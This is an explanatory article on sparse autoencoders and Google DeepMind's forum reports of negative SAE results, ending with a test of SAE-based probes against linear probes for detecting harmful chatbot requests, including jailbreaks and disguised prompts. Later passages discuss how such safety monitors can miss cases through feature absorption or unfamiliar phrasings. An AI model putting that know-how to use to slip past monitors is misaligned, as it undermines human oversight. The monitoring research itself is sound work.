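# Google DeepMind's forum reports of negative results on sparse autoencoders

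## What sparse autoencoders are and why the DeepMind team invested in them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites the numbers that make up this activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept a person would recognise. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by working out the computations that produce them. From 2023 to early 2025, a large part of the field's effort went into SAEs.

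Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team invested heavily in SAEs. It designed two of the better-known variants, and it trained more than 2,000 SAEs and released them for free. In some of the team's experiments, SAEs performed worse than hoped. The team published a number of these results as posts on the AI Alignment Forum because it did not think they were suited to papers. In the March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team would stop prioritizing fundamental SAE research.

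The Alignment Forum is a public website for technical discussion of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Its members' posts also appear on LessWrong, an older and larger community blog about reasoning and AI, where anyone can register and comment. Readers of both sites include employees of AI companies, academics, independent researchers and students hoping to enter the field.

### More concepts than dimensions

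A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the list passed from one layer to the next has 512 entries. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. It must encode everything the model has computed so far about the token.

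Reading the vector one entry at a time mostly fails, because an entry usually doesn't correspond to a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered the explanation that the SAE work rests on. They trained a tiny network to compress five artificial concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

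They called this superposition. An n-dimensional space has at most n directions at right angles to one another, so five directions in a plane must overlap, and a concept that is present makes concepts with overlapping directions look slightly present too. This interference does little harm when few concepts are present at once. The number of *almost* perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with n, so a large space can hold far more than n of them. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their result carries over from toy networks to real ones.

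If language models work this way, each activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions in which nearly all the weights are zero. Interpreting the model then starts with finding the directions.

### From activation to latents and back

An SAE looks for them in two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector x with n entries and returns a list f of M strengths, where M is much larger than n. The decoder turns those strengths back into a vector with n entries:

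$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here the W's are matrices and the b's are vectors of constants (biases), and the SAE learns all of them. In the early designs, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, call the SAE's units latents to distinguish them from the concepts that the language model may or may not use. Each latent has a fixed direction, which is one column of W_dec, and an activation strength on each token. The full set of directions is the dictionary.

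Training needs no labels. The SAE sees billions of activation vectors and adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the SAE's version of it. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of all the latents' strengths multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. Training also holds every direction at length one, because otherwise it could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. The sum stands in for the number of active latents, which is what researchers actually want to keep small. The average of that number over tokens is called the L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. But a count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for ordinary training, and the early designs therefore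 penalise the sum of the strengths, known as the L1 norm.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose an SAE has five latents for a two-dimensional activation, and its decoder directions form the pentagon from the toy model: (1, 0), (0.31, 0.95), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The encoder uses the same five directions, and the decoder bias is zero. The input is x = (2, 0.1), the first concept at strength 2 with a little noise.

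The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and gets 2.00, 0.71, −1.56, −1.68 and 0.52. With an encoder bias of zero, ReLU removes only the negative values. Three latents stay active, but two of them are false positives caused only by the overlap between directions. The decoder sums the three latents' contributions and returns (2.38, 0.18), for a squared error of 0.15.

An encoder bias of −0.8 removes the false alarms. The strengths become 1.20, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so only the correct latent is active. But the bias also cuts that latent's strength from 2.00 to 1.20, so the decoder returns (1.20, 0) and the squared error rises to 0.65.

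Training favors the version with the lower total loss, and which one that is depends on λ. At λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.48 for the crowded version and 0.77 for the sparse one, so training favors the crowded version. At λ = 0.5, the losses are 1.77 and 1.25, so it favors the sparse one. Toy networks make the same tradeoff. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a nonlinear decoder suppresses small interference but also shrinks the values that remain.

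### The hope of a complete inventory

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to try this on real language models. They used an automated score to judge many latents at once. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires, writes a short explanation, and then uses that explanation to predict how strongly the latent fires on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. On average, the latents scored higher than neurons and the directions found by older statistical methods, though the advantage was minimal in the last layer. Scores varied a lot between latents. Among the first five in one dictionary, one explained as "the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and another scored −0.11.

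Cunningham and colleagues connected this to the larger goal of "enumerative safety". They hoped for a complete, human-readable list of a model's features that could be used to guarantee that the model would not do something dangerous, such as deceive its users. An SAE seemed a plausible way to produce such a list because researchers don't have to specify in advance what to look for, so the dictionary would also include concepts they had not thought of.

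The next problem was making SAEs work on large models, and within a year it looked solvable. Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had split 512 neurons of a one-layer model into 4,096 latents. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. A month later, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. They reasoned that an autoencoder must be very large "to recover all relevant features".

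The same papers contained reasons for caution. Gao and colleagues point out that only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary were alive, meaning that they fired at least once in 10 million tokens. Their own SAE had far fewer dead latents. But when they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The reconstructions evidently lost much of what GPT-4 had learned, so it is hard to call the SAE's inventory of features complete.

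### What the DeepMind team built

In its early work, the DeepMind team tried to improve reconstruction without giving up sparsity. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, April 2024) addressed a defect called shrinkage. The L1 penalty grows with the strength of each latent, so the SAE learns to understate the strength of latents that should be active. In the simplest case, there is one latent, its correct strength is 1, and λ is 1. The loss is then (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = ½. The SAE therefore outputs half the correct strength, even though f = 1 would give a perfect reconstruction.

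The team's remedy, the Gated SAE, separates two jobs that the ordinary encoder does at once. One part of the encoder (the gate) determines whether each latent is active, another estimates how strong it is, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the gate. The team tested the design on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Gated SAEs took up to 50% more compute to train, so they gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. The gated version still needed only about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. In a small double-blind study, human raters found latents from the two kinds of SAE similarly interpretable, and the team could not tell which was better.

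In July 2024 came a simpler design with the same aim. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, kept the ordinary encoder and swapped ReLU for a function called JumpReLU:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training sets a separate positive threshold θ for each latent. In the pentagon example, a threshold of 0.8 with no encoder bias removes the false alarms at 0.71 and 0.52 and leaves the first latent at 2.00. Only that latent is active, the reconstruction is (2.00, 0), and the squared error falls to 0.01.

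The team also replaced the L1 penalty with a direct penalty on the number of active latents. This brings back the problem that a count has no useful gradient, because a tiny shift in a threshold changes nothing for almost every token. But the loss averaged over many tokens changes smoothly with the threshold. The team estimated that change from the values that fall in a narrow window around θ and used the estimate to train the thresholds.

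On Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open language models, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs at every level of sparsity. They did at least as well as TopK SAEs, the kind that Gao and colleagues used, which keep only the K strongest latents on each token. However, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. They made up under 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000 latents, so the problem seemed minor at the time.

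In August 2024, the team released Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs for other researchers to use. SAEs take much more computing power to train than probes or other simple tools, which limited what researchers outside the big companies could attempt. Lieberum and colleagues therefore trained SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, and for selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, many of which probably overlap. Including variants at different levels of sparsity, there are more than 2,000 SAEs. Training used more than 20% of the computing power that went into GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations on disk. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), a successor,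 Gemma Scope 2, covers the whole Gemma 3 family.

Only the hoped-for uses explain the size of this investment. Lieberum and colleagues listed detecting and fixing hallucinations, debugging unexpected behaviour and preventing deception by autonomous AI agents. They also called SAEs an immature technique and included "validating or red-teaming SAEs as an approach" among the open problems. The Gated SAE paper had said that even if the theory of superposition turned out to be wrong, a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be a good starting point for further work.

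### No answer key

It is hard to know whether a decomposition is faithful in the sense that matters. Nobody has a list of the concepts inside a language model, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary the way they can check an image classifier's labels against the pictures. Bricken and colleagues searched for a single metric they could use to judge whether their SAE was working, but found none satisfactory. They relied instead on inspecting latents by hand, reconstruction error, how often latents fire, and toy models into which they had put the concepts themselves.

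Low reconstruction error and low L0 do not guarantee that an SAE explains anything either. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited latents could assign a separate latent to every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct each vector perfectly with one active latent, but explain nothing.

Inspecting latents by hand can also mislead, because people tend to look at the passages that activate a latent most strongly. A LessWrong post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, made this criticism about Anthropic's best-known latent, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When that latent is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge.

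Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and found that researchers can still compare a dictionary with the true one only on synthetic data. Results on synthetic data can be sensitive to the SAE's settings. In one experiment they cite, with 128 known features, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 latents per input and 23.4% when it kept 50. Researchers could not have observed this difference directly on a real language model.

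An SAE latent can also give wrong answers because it fails to fire on some inputs that fit its apparent meaning. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined a Gemma Scope SAE with a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". The latent fired on a wide range of words beginning with S, but not on "short", where a different latent specific to that word fired instead.

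The sparsity penalty causes this. "Short" starts with S, so a full description of the word would use both latents. The SAE can use just one by mixing some of the "starts with S" direction into the "short" latent and leaving the general latent off, with no loss in reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. They also checked that the mixed-in part matters to the model. Deleting the "short" latent badly damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but deleting it had no significant effect if they first removed its "starts with S" component.

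They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Absorption is harmless for the letter S, but suppose the general latent meant "the user is asking for something dangerous" and a more specific latent had taken over some of its cases. A monitor that tracked only the general latent would miss those cases, and nobody could discover the gap by looking at the examples on which that latent fires.

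### Probes and unfamiliar data

Even without an answer key, researchers can test whether an SAE helps with a downstream task, which is a job they can describe without mentioning interpretability. Such a task has a right answer, and researchers can compare the SAE with a baseline, the simpler method that people would otherwise use.

The usual baseline for detecting a concept is a linear probe. A researcher records the model's activations x on examples with and without the concept, then fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. An ordinary probe is dense, meaning it can use every entry of x. A k-sparse SAE probe is the same kind of classifier restricted to k of an SAE's latents, with k often as low as 1. On the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues found no Gemma Scope latent that matched a linear probe.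 Linear probes have the advantage of labels, but they can only find concepts that someone already knew to look for.

Researchers often grade such classifiers by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a harmful request with a harmless one, and the harmful request scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC measures only ranking, so a classifier with an AUROC of 1.0 can still make mistakes if its cut-off is in the wrong place.

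A probe may also score well on familiar data without detecting what it was meant to detect. If every complaint in a set of customer emails came through a web form that adds the same closing line, a probe for complaints can succeed by detecting that line. Testing the probe on more emails from the same collection will not expose this spurious correlation. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses a different kind of data, such as complaints sent by text message. This is closer to the conditions in which a safety monitor would be used, since people trying to get past a monitor will not phrase their requests like its training examples.

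## The April 2024 update: small experiments, replications and failures

The first of the team's forum reports, Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, came out on 19 April 2024. It contains seven research notes that did not meet the team's bar for a paper. Six are about SAEs, and the seventh describes software for reading and changing a model's activations, which the team released that July as the Mishax library.

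In a shorter companion post, the Google DeepMind team said its two main goals at the time were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The results were mixed, and the team warned that it expected some of the notes to be wrong.

| What the team tried | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a model with one "anger" latent | Better than the existing steering vector | Positive |
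| Building a "wedding" vector from readable latents | Much worse than the original vector | Negative |
| Deleting irrelevant latents from the wedding vector | Better than the original vector | Positive |
| Replacing the SAE's encoder with an optimisation algorithm | Better reconstruction, unknown effect on interpretability | Positive, with an open question |
| Anthropic's "ghost grads" | Worse than an older method, then about level after a correction | Negative, then a draw |
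| Three of Anthropic's training tips | One sometimes helped | Mostly negative |
| Studying SAEs on toy models | Neither kind of toy model was suitable | Negative |
| Scoring latents with Gemini Ultra | Some signal, possibly biased | Inconclusive |

### Steering with latents

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining. A researcher records the model's activations on one prompt and adds them to its activations on another, so the output takes on some property of the first prompt. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda chose to study steering because they were unsure how useful interpretability was for safety. They wrote that interpretability was "not currently very useful for downstream applications", whereas steering had shown early promise against problems such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

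Conmy and Nanda worked with GPT-2 XL, which Turner and colleagues had used to introduce the technique in 2023. The SAEs had 131,072 latents, with about 60 active on each token. Replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstructions raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) from 2.88 to 3.06, while replacing them with zeros raised it above 10. The SAE scored about 97.5% on loss recovered, a measure that compares these two increases. Conmy and Nanda still didn't think it was particularly good, because most of its latents were dead.

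They judged each steering vector by how often the model's continuations contained a word from a target list, and by how much the vector raised the model's loss on ordinary text. Increasing a vector's strength usually increases both, up to a point, so they tried each vector at many strengths and compared the curves. One vector is a Pareto improvement on another if it steers more for the same increase in loss, or raises the loss less for the same amount of steering.

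Turner and colleagues had made an "anger" vector by subtracting the activations on "Calm" from those on "Anger", and added it to the activations on the prompt "I think you're". Conmy and Nanda ran the activations on "Anger" through the SAE. The most active latent on the word's second token clearly represented anger, though it made up only 16% of the total latent strength there. Adding only that latent's direction was a Pareto improvement over adding the full vector.

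However, counting words from a list was a crude test of anger. One continuation passed because it contained "idiot", but it then became a story about a package with a letter inside. Another called the reader a fool and a child but failed because neither word was on the list.

The wedding vector was harder. It was the difference between the activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Once Conmy and Nanda set aside the latents that fire on most tokens, nearly all the rest were readable. But many were near-duplicates, including two latents for "wedding(s)", and many represented trivial things such as plurals, words ending in "-ly" and blank spaces.

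Conmy and Nanda first kept only a few readable latents that seemed relevant, such as those for weddings and for talking about something. The resulting vector did much worse than the original. They then passed both prompts through the SAE and subtracted one full reconstruction from the other. This vector was slightly better than the original at very small and very large strengths but notably worse in between.

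Conmy and Nanda found that some of the important latents missing from the hand-picked version came from the *negative* prompt. Subtracting three to five of them improved the vector drastically. They did not know why subtracting these latents, which seemed to represent the word "constantly", mattered so much.

The SAE was more useful for cleaning up the original vector. Turner's method pads the shorter prompt with spaces, and two latents in the wedding vector represented only those spaces. Removing their directions from the vector gave a Pareto improvement. This use of an SAE doesn't require a good reconstruction, because it leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

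Before these experiments, Conmy and Nanda had thought it much more likely that SAEs were merely finding clusters in the data. The anger latent was evidence against that, because adding it changed what the model wrote. The wedding results showed that a researcher can read almost every latent in a vector and still pick the wrong ones. A commenter suggested a simpler way to clean up a steering vector: average over many pairs of prompts so that the irrelevant parts cancel out. The team had not tried this, so the clean-up may not have needed an SAE.

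### Solving for the strengths without the encoder

Lewis Smith wanted to judge an SAE's dictionary separately from its encoder, so he replaced the encoder of a trained SAE with an optimisation algorithm that found the strengths of the dictionary's features for each activation. He called this inference-time optimisation.

Finding the best combination of, say, 20 directions from a large dictionary is not feasible exactly, because in the worst case it means checking every possible set of 20. Smith used an approximate method from 2008 called gradient pursuit, adapted so that strengths cannot be negative:

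1. Start with every strength at zero. The residual r, the part of the activation x that remains unexplained, is then x itself.
2. Take the dot product of r with every direction in the dictionary, and add the latent with the largest one to the active set.
3. Adjust the strengths of all active latents together. Let v hold the dot product of r with each active direction, and zero for every other latent. Let c be the sum of the active directions weighted by v. Add λv to the strengths, where λ = (r · c)/(c · c) is the step size that reduces the squared error most.
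4. Set any negative strength to zero, recompute r, and go back to step 2 until the number of rounds equals the desired L0.

The pentagon from the previous section shows why gradient pursuit can reconstruct an activation more accurately than an encoder. Suppose the activation contains the first direction, (1, 0), at strength 2 and the second, (0.31, 0.95), at strength 1, so that x = (2.31, 0.95). A ReLU encoder with no bias, using the same directions, returns strengths of 2.31 and 1.62. Both are too high because the encoder counts the overlap between the directions twice, and the squared error is 0.60. Gradient pursuit also gives the first latent a strength of 2.31, but it then subtracts that latent's contribution, which leaves (0, 0.95), and fits the second latent to this remainder. The second latent gets a strength of 0.90, and the squared error is 0.09.

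On a one-layer language model, gradient pursuit recovered significantly more of the loss than the SAEs' own encoders at the same L0. Gradient pursuit did very poorly with a random dictionary of the same size, so its performance depended on the directions the SAEs had learned.

Smith could now compare dictionaries at any sparsity, whatever sparsity their SAEs were trained to reach. The best dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of 99, and it remained the best even when gradient pursuit used far fewer latents. At an L0 of 20, for example, a dictionary from an SAE with an L0 of about 100 recovered more of the loss than an SAE trained to reach 20. Smith saw similar results at other places in the model and in larger models. He also saw the same pattern when he used the original encoder and kept only its strongest latents. He suggested that researchers should perhaps train SAEs to be less sparse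 than they want and make them sparser afterwards.

It remained unclear whether the new reconstructions were as interpretable. Smith looked at a few latents by hand and saw no obvious loss of interpretability. In the one latent he plotted, the encoder and gradient pursuit mostly agreed on strong activations, but their weak activations were barely correlated. A commenter guessed that the gain came from "fiddly uninterpretable things at low activation levels".

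The team replied that gradient pursuit had also beaten two intermediate methods. In one, the encoder chose the latents and an optimiser set only their strengths. In the other, the team rescaled the encoder's strengths to correct for shrinkage. This is good evidence that gradient pursuit chooses latents that reconstruct better, but the team had not run a blind comparison of how readable the chosen latents were.

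There was also a theoretical objection that a more powerful method might find directions the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues had deliberately used a simple encoder because a language model probably cannot run an iterative algorithm to read its own activations. Smith thought the objection was important but less serious for his experiment, since an ordinary SAE had learned the dictionary.

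Other researchers extended the idea. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an SAE's encoder cannot always infer the right strengths even when the problem is solvable. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, avoided SAE training by building a dictionary from the model's own activations, adding those that a related algorithm reconstructed poorly from the existing entries. The forum post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* used gradient pursuit to interpret other steering vectors.

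### Reviving dead latents

Two of the notes tested advice from Anthropic, whose interpretability team published informal monthly updates. Much of this advice concerned dead latents, which have stopped firing. The sparsity penalty pushes a latent's strength down whenever it fires, and ReLU gives it no gradient while it is off, so a dead latent has little chance to recover. The DeepMind team usually handled this by resampling, which meant resetting the dead latents' weights at intervals during training so that they would explain activations the live latents reconstructed badly.

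In the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton proposed an alternative called ghost grads, which adds a term to the SAE's loss. The SAE makes a second pass using only the dead latents, with an exponential function in place of ReLU so that each produces some output. The method scales their combined output to half the size of the SAE's reconstruction error, then measures how well the output matches that error. The resulting gradient makes dead latents more likely to fire and shifts them towards what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Jermyn and Templeton found that ghost grads did at least as well as resampling for the same number of live latents.

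Senthooran Rajamanoharan could not reproduce this result. In his experiments, ghost grads typically recovered less of the loss than resampling at a given L0. He worked through the gradient and found a likely cause. The method fixes the size of the dead latents' combined output, so the push on each one depends on how many others are dead. A single dead latent gets the whole push that 1,000 dead latents would share.

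He corrected this by multiplying the new term by the fraction of latents that are dead. In an SAE with 10,000 latents, 1,000 dead latents would each get a thousandth of the push multiplied by 0.1, and a single dead latent would get the whole push multiplied by 0.0001, which is the same amount. With this change, ghost grads performed about as well as resampling on models from one layer up to the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia.

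The correction may also explain why Anthropic's results got worse when it fixed a bug. Anthropic reported in February that the bug had caused its code to treat every latent as dead at the start of training. Rajamanoharan found that treating every latent as dead also helped with the original method, but not with his corrected one. He conjectured that it weakens the push on each latent, which his rescaling already did on purpose.

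He still saw no compelling reason to abandon resampling. The choice soon mattered less, because Anthropic's April issue described a new training recipe that left fewer than 1% of latents dead at the end of training and so used neither method. Anthropic's researchers believed their most important change was to let the decoder vectors have any length and to include that length in the sparsity penalty.

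Rajamanoharan also tested three of Anthropic's training tips from February:

- Setting a parameter of the training algorithm called beta1 to zero, which removes its running average of past gradients, sometimes helped and never hurt. The team adopted it.
- Letting the decoder's directions be shorter than one, instead of exactly one, made no difference to performance.
- Removing a bias applied before the encoder was slightly harmful at the old beta1 setting and roughly neutral at the new one. The team kept the bias.

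Even the successful tip, on beta1, depended on the rest of the training set-up. By March, Anthropic had found that some of its earlier recommendations, including this one, no longer helped after bug fixes and other changes to its own set-up.

### Toy models with known answers

Experiments on language models are slow as well as lacking an answer key, so Smith looked for small artificial models that have one.

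He started with Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition and found it too easy. SAEs usually recovered its concepts perfectly, even without resampling or ghost grads. Performance also changed sharply when the SAE had as many latents as there were true concepts. The team had never seen such a clear signal in language models, so a training method that worked on the toy model could easily fail on a language model.

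Smith then tried Tracr, which converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that language models use. The program specifies exactly what the network computes. But Tracr gives every variable its own dimension, so there is no superposition for an SAE to undo, and Smith tried to create some by compressing the network's activations into fewer dimensions.

This tended to change the computation he wanted to preserve. If the compression was flexible enough to work well, the network could learn a different algorithm from the one in the program. In an example from the original Tracr paper, a network with 14 dimensions seemed to work when compressed to little more than six. When Smith examined such networks, he was not convinced that they still followed the program, because they made mistakes that the program does not make.

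Smith came to suspect that the approach was wrong in principle. A language model handles many tasks, most of which are irrelevant to any given text, so it can store the variables for two unrelated tasks in overlapping directions with little interference. A Tracr network always performs the same task, so its variables are in use together and overlap would cause constant interference. Smith gave up on compressing Tracr networks and published the failure partly to save others the effort.

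### Scoring latents without an answer key

The team had no realistic model whose concepts they knew, so they had to judge SAEs by indirect measures, which could mislead. One such measure, loss recovered, depends on how much the model's loss rises when a layer's activations are set to zero. For the GPT-2 XL SAE, a rise in loss of 0.18 gave a score of about 97.5%, because zeroing the activations raised the loss far more. If zeroing them had raised it by only 0.5, the score would have been 64%. Rajamanoharan therefore reported the change in loss itself for larger models, though he wasn't fully satisfied with that either.

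In February, Anthropic described a new sparsity penalty that improved the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin. But it made the latents much harder to interpret, because many more of them fired very frequently.

Tom Lieberum tested a more direct measure, the auto-interpretability score that Cunningham and colleagues had used. He had Google's Gemini Ultra write the explanations and predict activation strengths on a scale from 0 to 10. It answered almost entirely with 0s and 10s, which made the scores noisy. It would also offer an explanation, however bad, for any set of passages, so the prediction step was essential.

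Gemini was good at explaining latents that respond to a single token but had difficulty with those that depend on several earlier words, especially distant ones. This could bias research on SAEs, since a new design that learned more single-token latents and fewer subtle ones would score higher while being less useful. Lieberum had not seen this happen, but he still drew no strong conclusions from the scores.

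Gemini did explain one latent that the researchers could not, though they said they had tried for only 30 seconds. According to Gemini, the latent fired after "why", or after a possessive followed by a noun, especially a noun for a group. Gemini hallucinated some of the example numbers it cited as evidence.

All of these measures compare one SAE with another. Only the steering experiments compared SAEs with a simpler method, and their task was to make an old model insult someone or mention weddings. The update did not compare SAEs with linear probes or test whether they help with a practical task. The failures it reported were in training and measuring SAEs, and the team responded by trying to improve them. Five days after the update, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the Gated SAE design.

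## The March 2025 test: detecting harmful requests with SAEs and with linear probes

In the March 2025 post, Smith and colleagues compared SAEs with linear probes on the practical task of recognising harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised in ways absent from the training data. Linear probes did this almost perfectly. Probes that used a few SAE latents did nearly as well on familiar prompts but worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

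### The prediction

The team reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, they should already make possible something that is hard without them. It therefore looked for a downstream task with a strong baseline. An SAE method would pass if it beat the baseline, or if it came close while working in a different way.

The team expected SAEs to have an edge on unfamiliar data. Linear probes learn from labels, so it would be unsurprising if they did better on data like their training set. But a dense probe can put a little weight on every entry of an activation vector, which lets it fit many slight patterns that happen to go with the label. A probe limited to a few latents can't do this. If each latent stood for a concept the model uses, the probe would have to rely on the most important concepts, and these should still predict the label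 in new data. Limiting the probe in this way would give it an inductive bias, which is a preference for some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

### The prompts and their disguises

Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Arthur Conmy ran the experiment on Gemma 2 9B IT, a 9-billion-parameter model that Google trained to follow instructions. The probes had to detect whether the user was asking for something harmful, regardless of how the model responded.

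Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, which is text intended to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. These requests didn't look harmful. The team also made some prompts harmless by adding instructions but kept the alarming words, for example by asking the model only to count the words. A probe that merely reacted to alarming words would wrongly classify these prompts as harmful.

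| | Training and validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), prompts that chatbots often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and one adversarial string of text | Two other jailbreaks |
| Harmless rewrites | Count the words; ignore one numbered instruction in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |
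| Examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

When the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it put the weaker ones in the training data to make the OOD test harder. Both the sources and the jailbreaks changed between training and testing, so a single OOD score cannot show which change caused a probe's mistakes.

### Where the probes read, and what they could use

A probe has to return one score for a prompt of many tokens, and the team tried two ways of doing this. In max-pooling, the probe receives each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. The other method uses the activations at one fixed token. Max-pooling was generally the best, but using the token that marks the end of the user's turn worked about as well. The team suspected that the model gathers information about harmfulness at that token. Layer 20 gave the most reliable results.

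For the k-sparse SAE probes, the team tried values of k from 2 to 50 and chose the latents in two ways:

- **Difference in means.** For each latent j, subtract its mean strength on harmless training prompts from its mean strength on harmful ones, Δ_j = mean(f_j | harmful) − mean(f_j | harmless). Sort the latents by this difference and keep the top k.
- **L1 regression.** Train a classifier on all the latents with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which pushes most weights to zero. Adjust the penalty until about k latents have nonzero weights, then train a new classifier on those latents without the penalty.

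Sorting by the difference in means scores each latent separately, so it can select several that carry the same information, while regression fits them together. The two methods gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the sparse probes failed because of a poor method for choosing latents.

The team also trained dense linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. This isn't a practical way to monitor a model, but it tests whether the SAE keeps the information a probe needs. With the decoder from the first section, the score of such a probe is

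$$w\cdot\hat{x} + b = \sum_j f_j(x)\,(w\cdot d_j) + w\cdot b_{dec} + b$$

where d_j is the direction of latent j. The probe can therefore draw on every active latent. If it does worse than a probe on the original activations, the limit on k cannot be the reason.

### What the probes scored

The post gives these figures for the dense probes. The lower two rows show how much performance the probe lost when given an SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The fine-tuned SAE was trained further on chat data.

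| | Training | Familiar test data | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the linear probe on activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss from using Gemma Scope reconstructions | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss from using the fine-tuned SAE's reconstructions | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

At an AUROC of 0.999, the linear probe misranked about one pair of prompts in 1,000. If the losses are also in AUROC, the probe on Gemma Scope's reconstructions scored about 0.951 OOD, so it misranked about 49 pairs in 1,000. The loss was roughly 27 times as large OOD as on familiar test data. The information that the SAE discarded hardly mattered on familiar prompts, so anyone who tested only on those would have missed the problem. Fine-tuning recovered less than a fifth of the OOD loss.

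The sparse probes' scores appear only in plots, and the post's summary describes them less favourably than the body does:

- On single latents, the summary calls them "much worse" than linear probes and unable to fit the training set. In the body, the best single latent from a fine-tuned SAE comes close to the linear probe in some cases.
- On larger probes, the summary puts the number of latents needed to fit the training set at about 20. In the body, five or more latents largely close the gap to the linear probe, though a small gap generally remains.
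- On reconstructions, the summary describes the probes as "significantly" worse OOD. The body calls them "slightly" worse in general.

The descriptions of k may refer to different standards, since a probe can close most of a gap before it fully fits the training data. But the post's text does not give the sizes of the gaps, which affect how damaging the result is. Both parts of the post report the main result, that sparse probes classified familiar prompts almost perfectly but transferred worse than dense probes.

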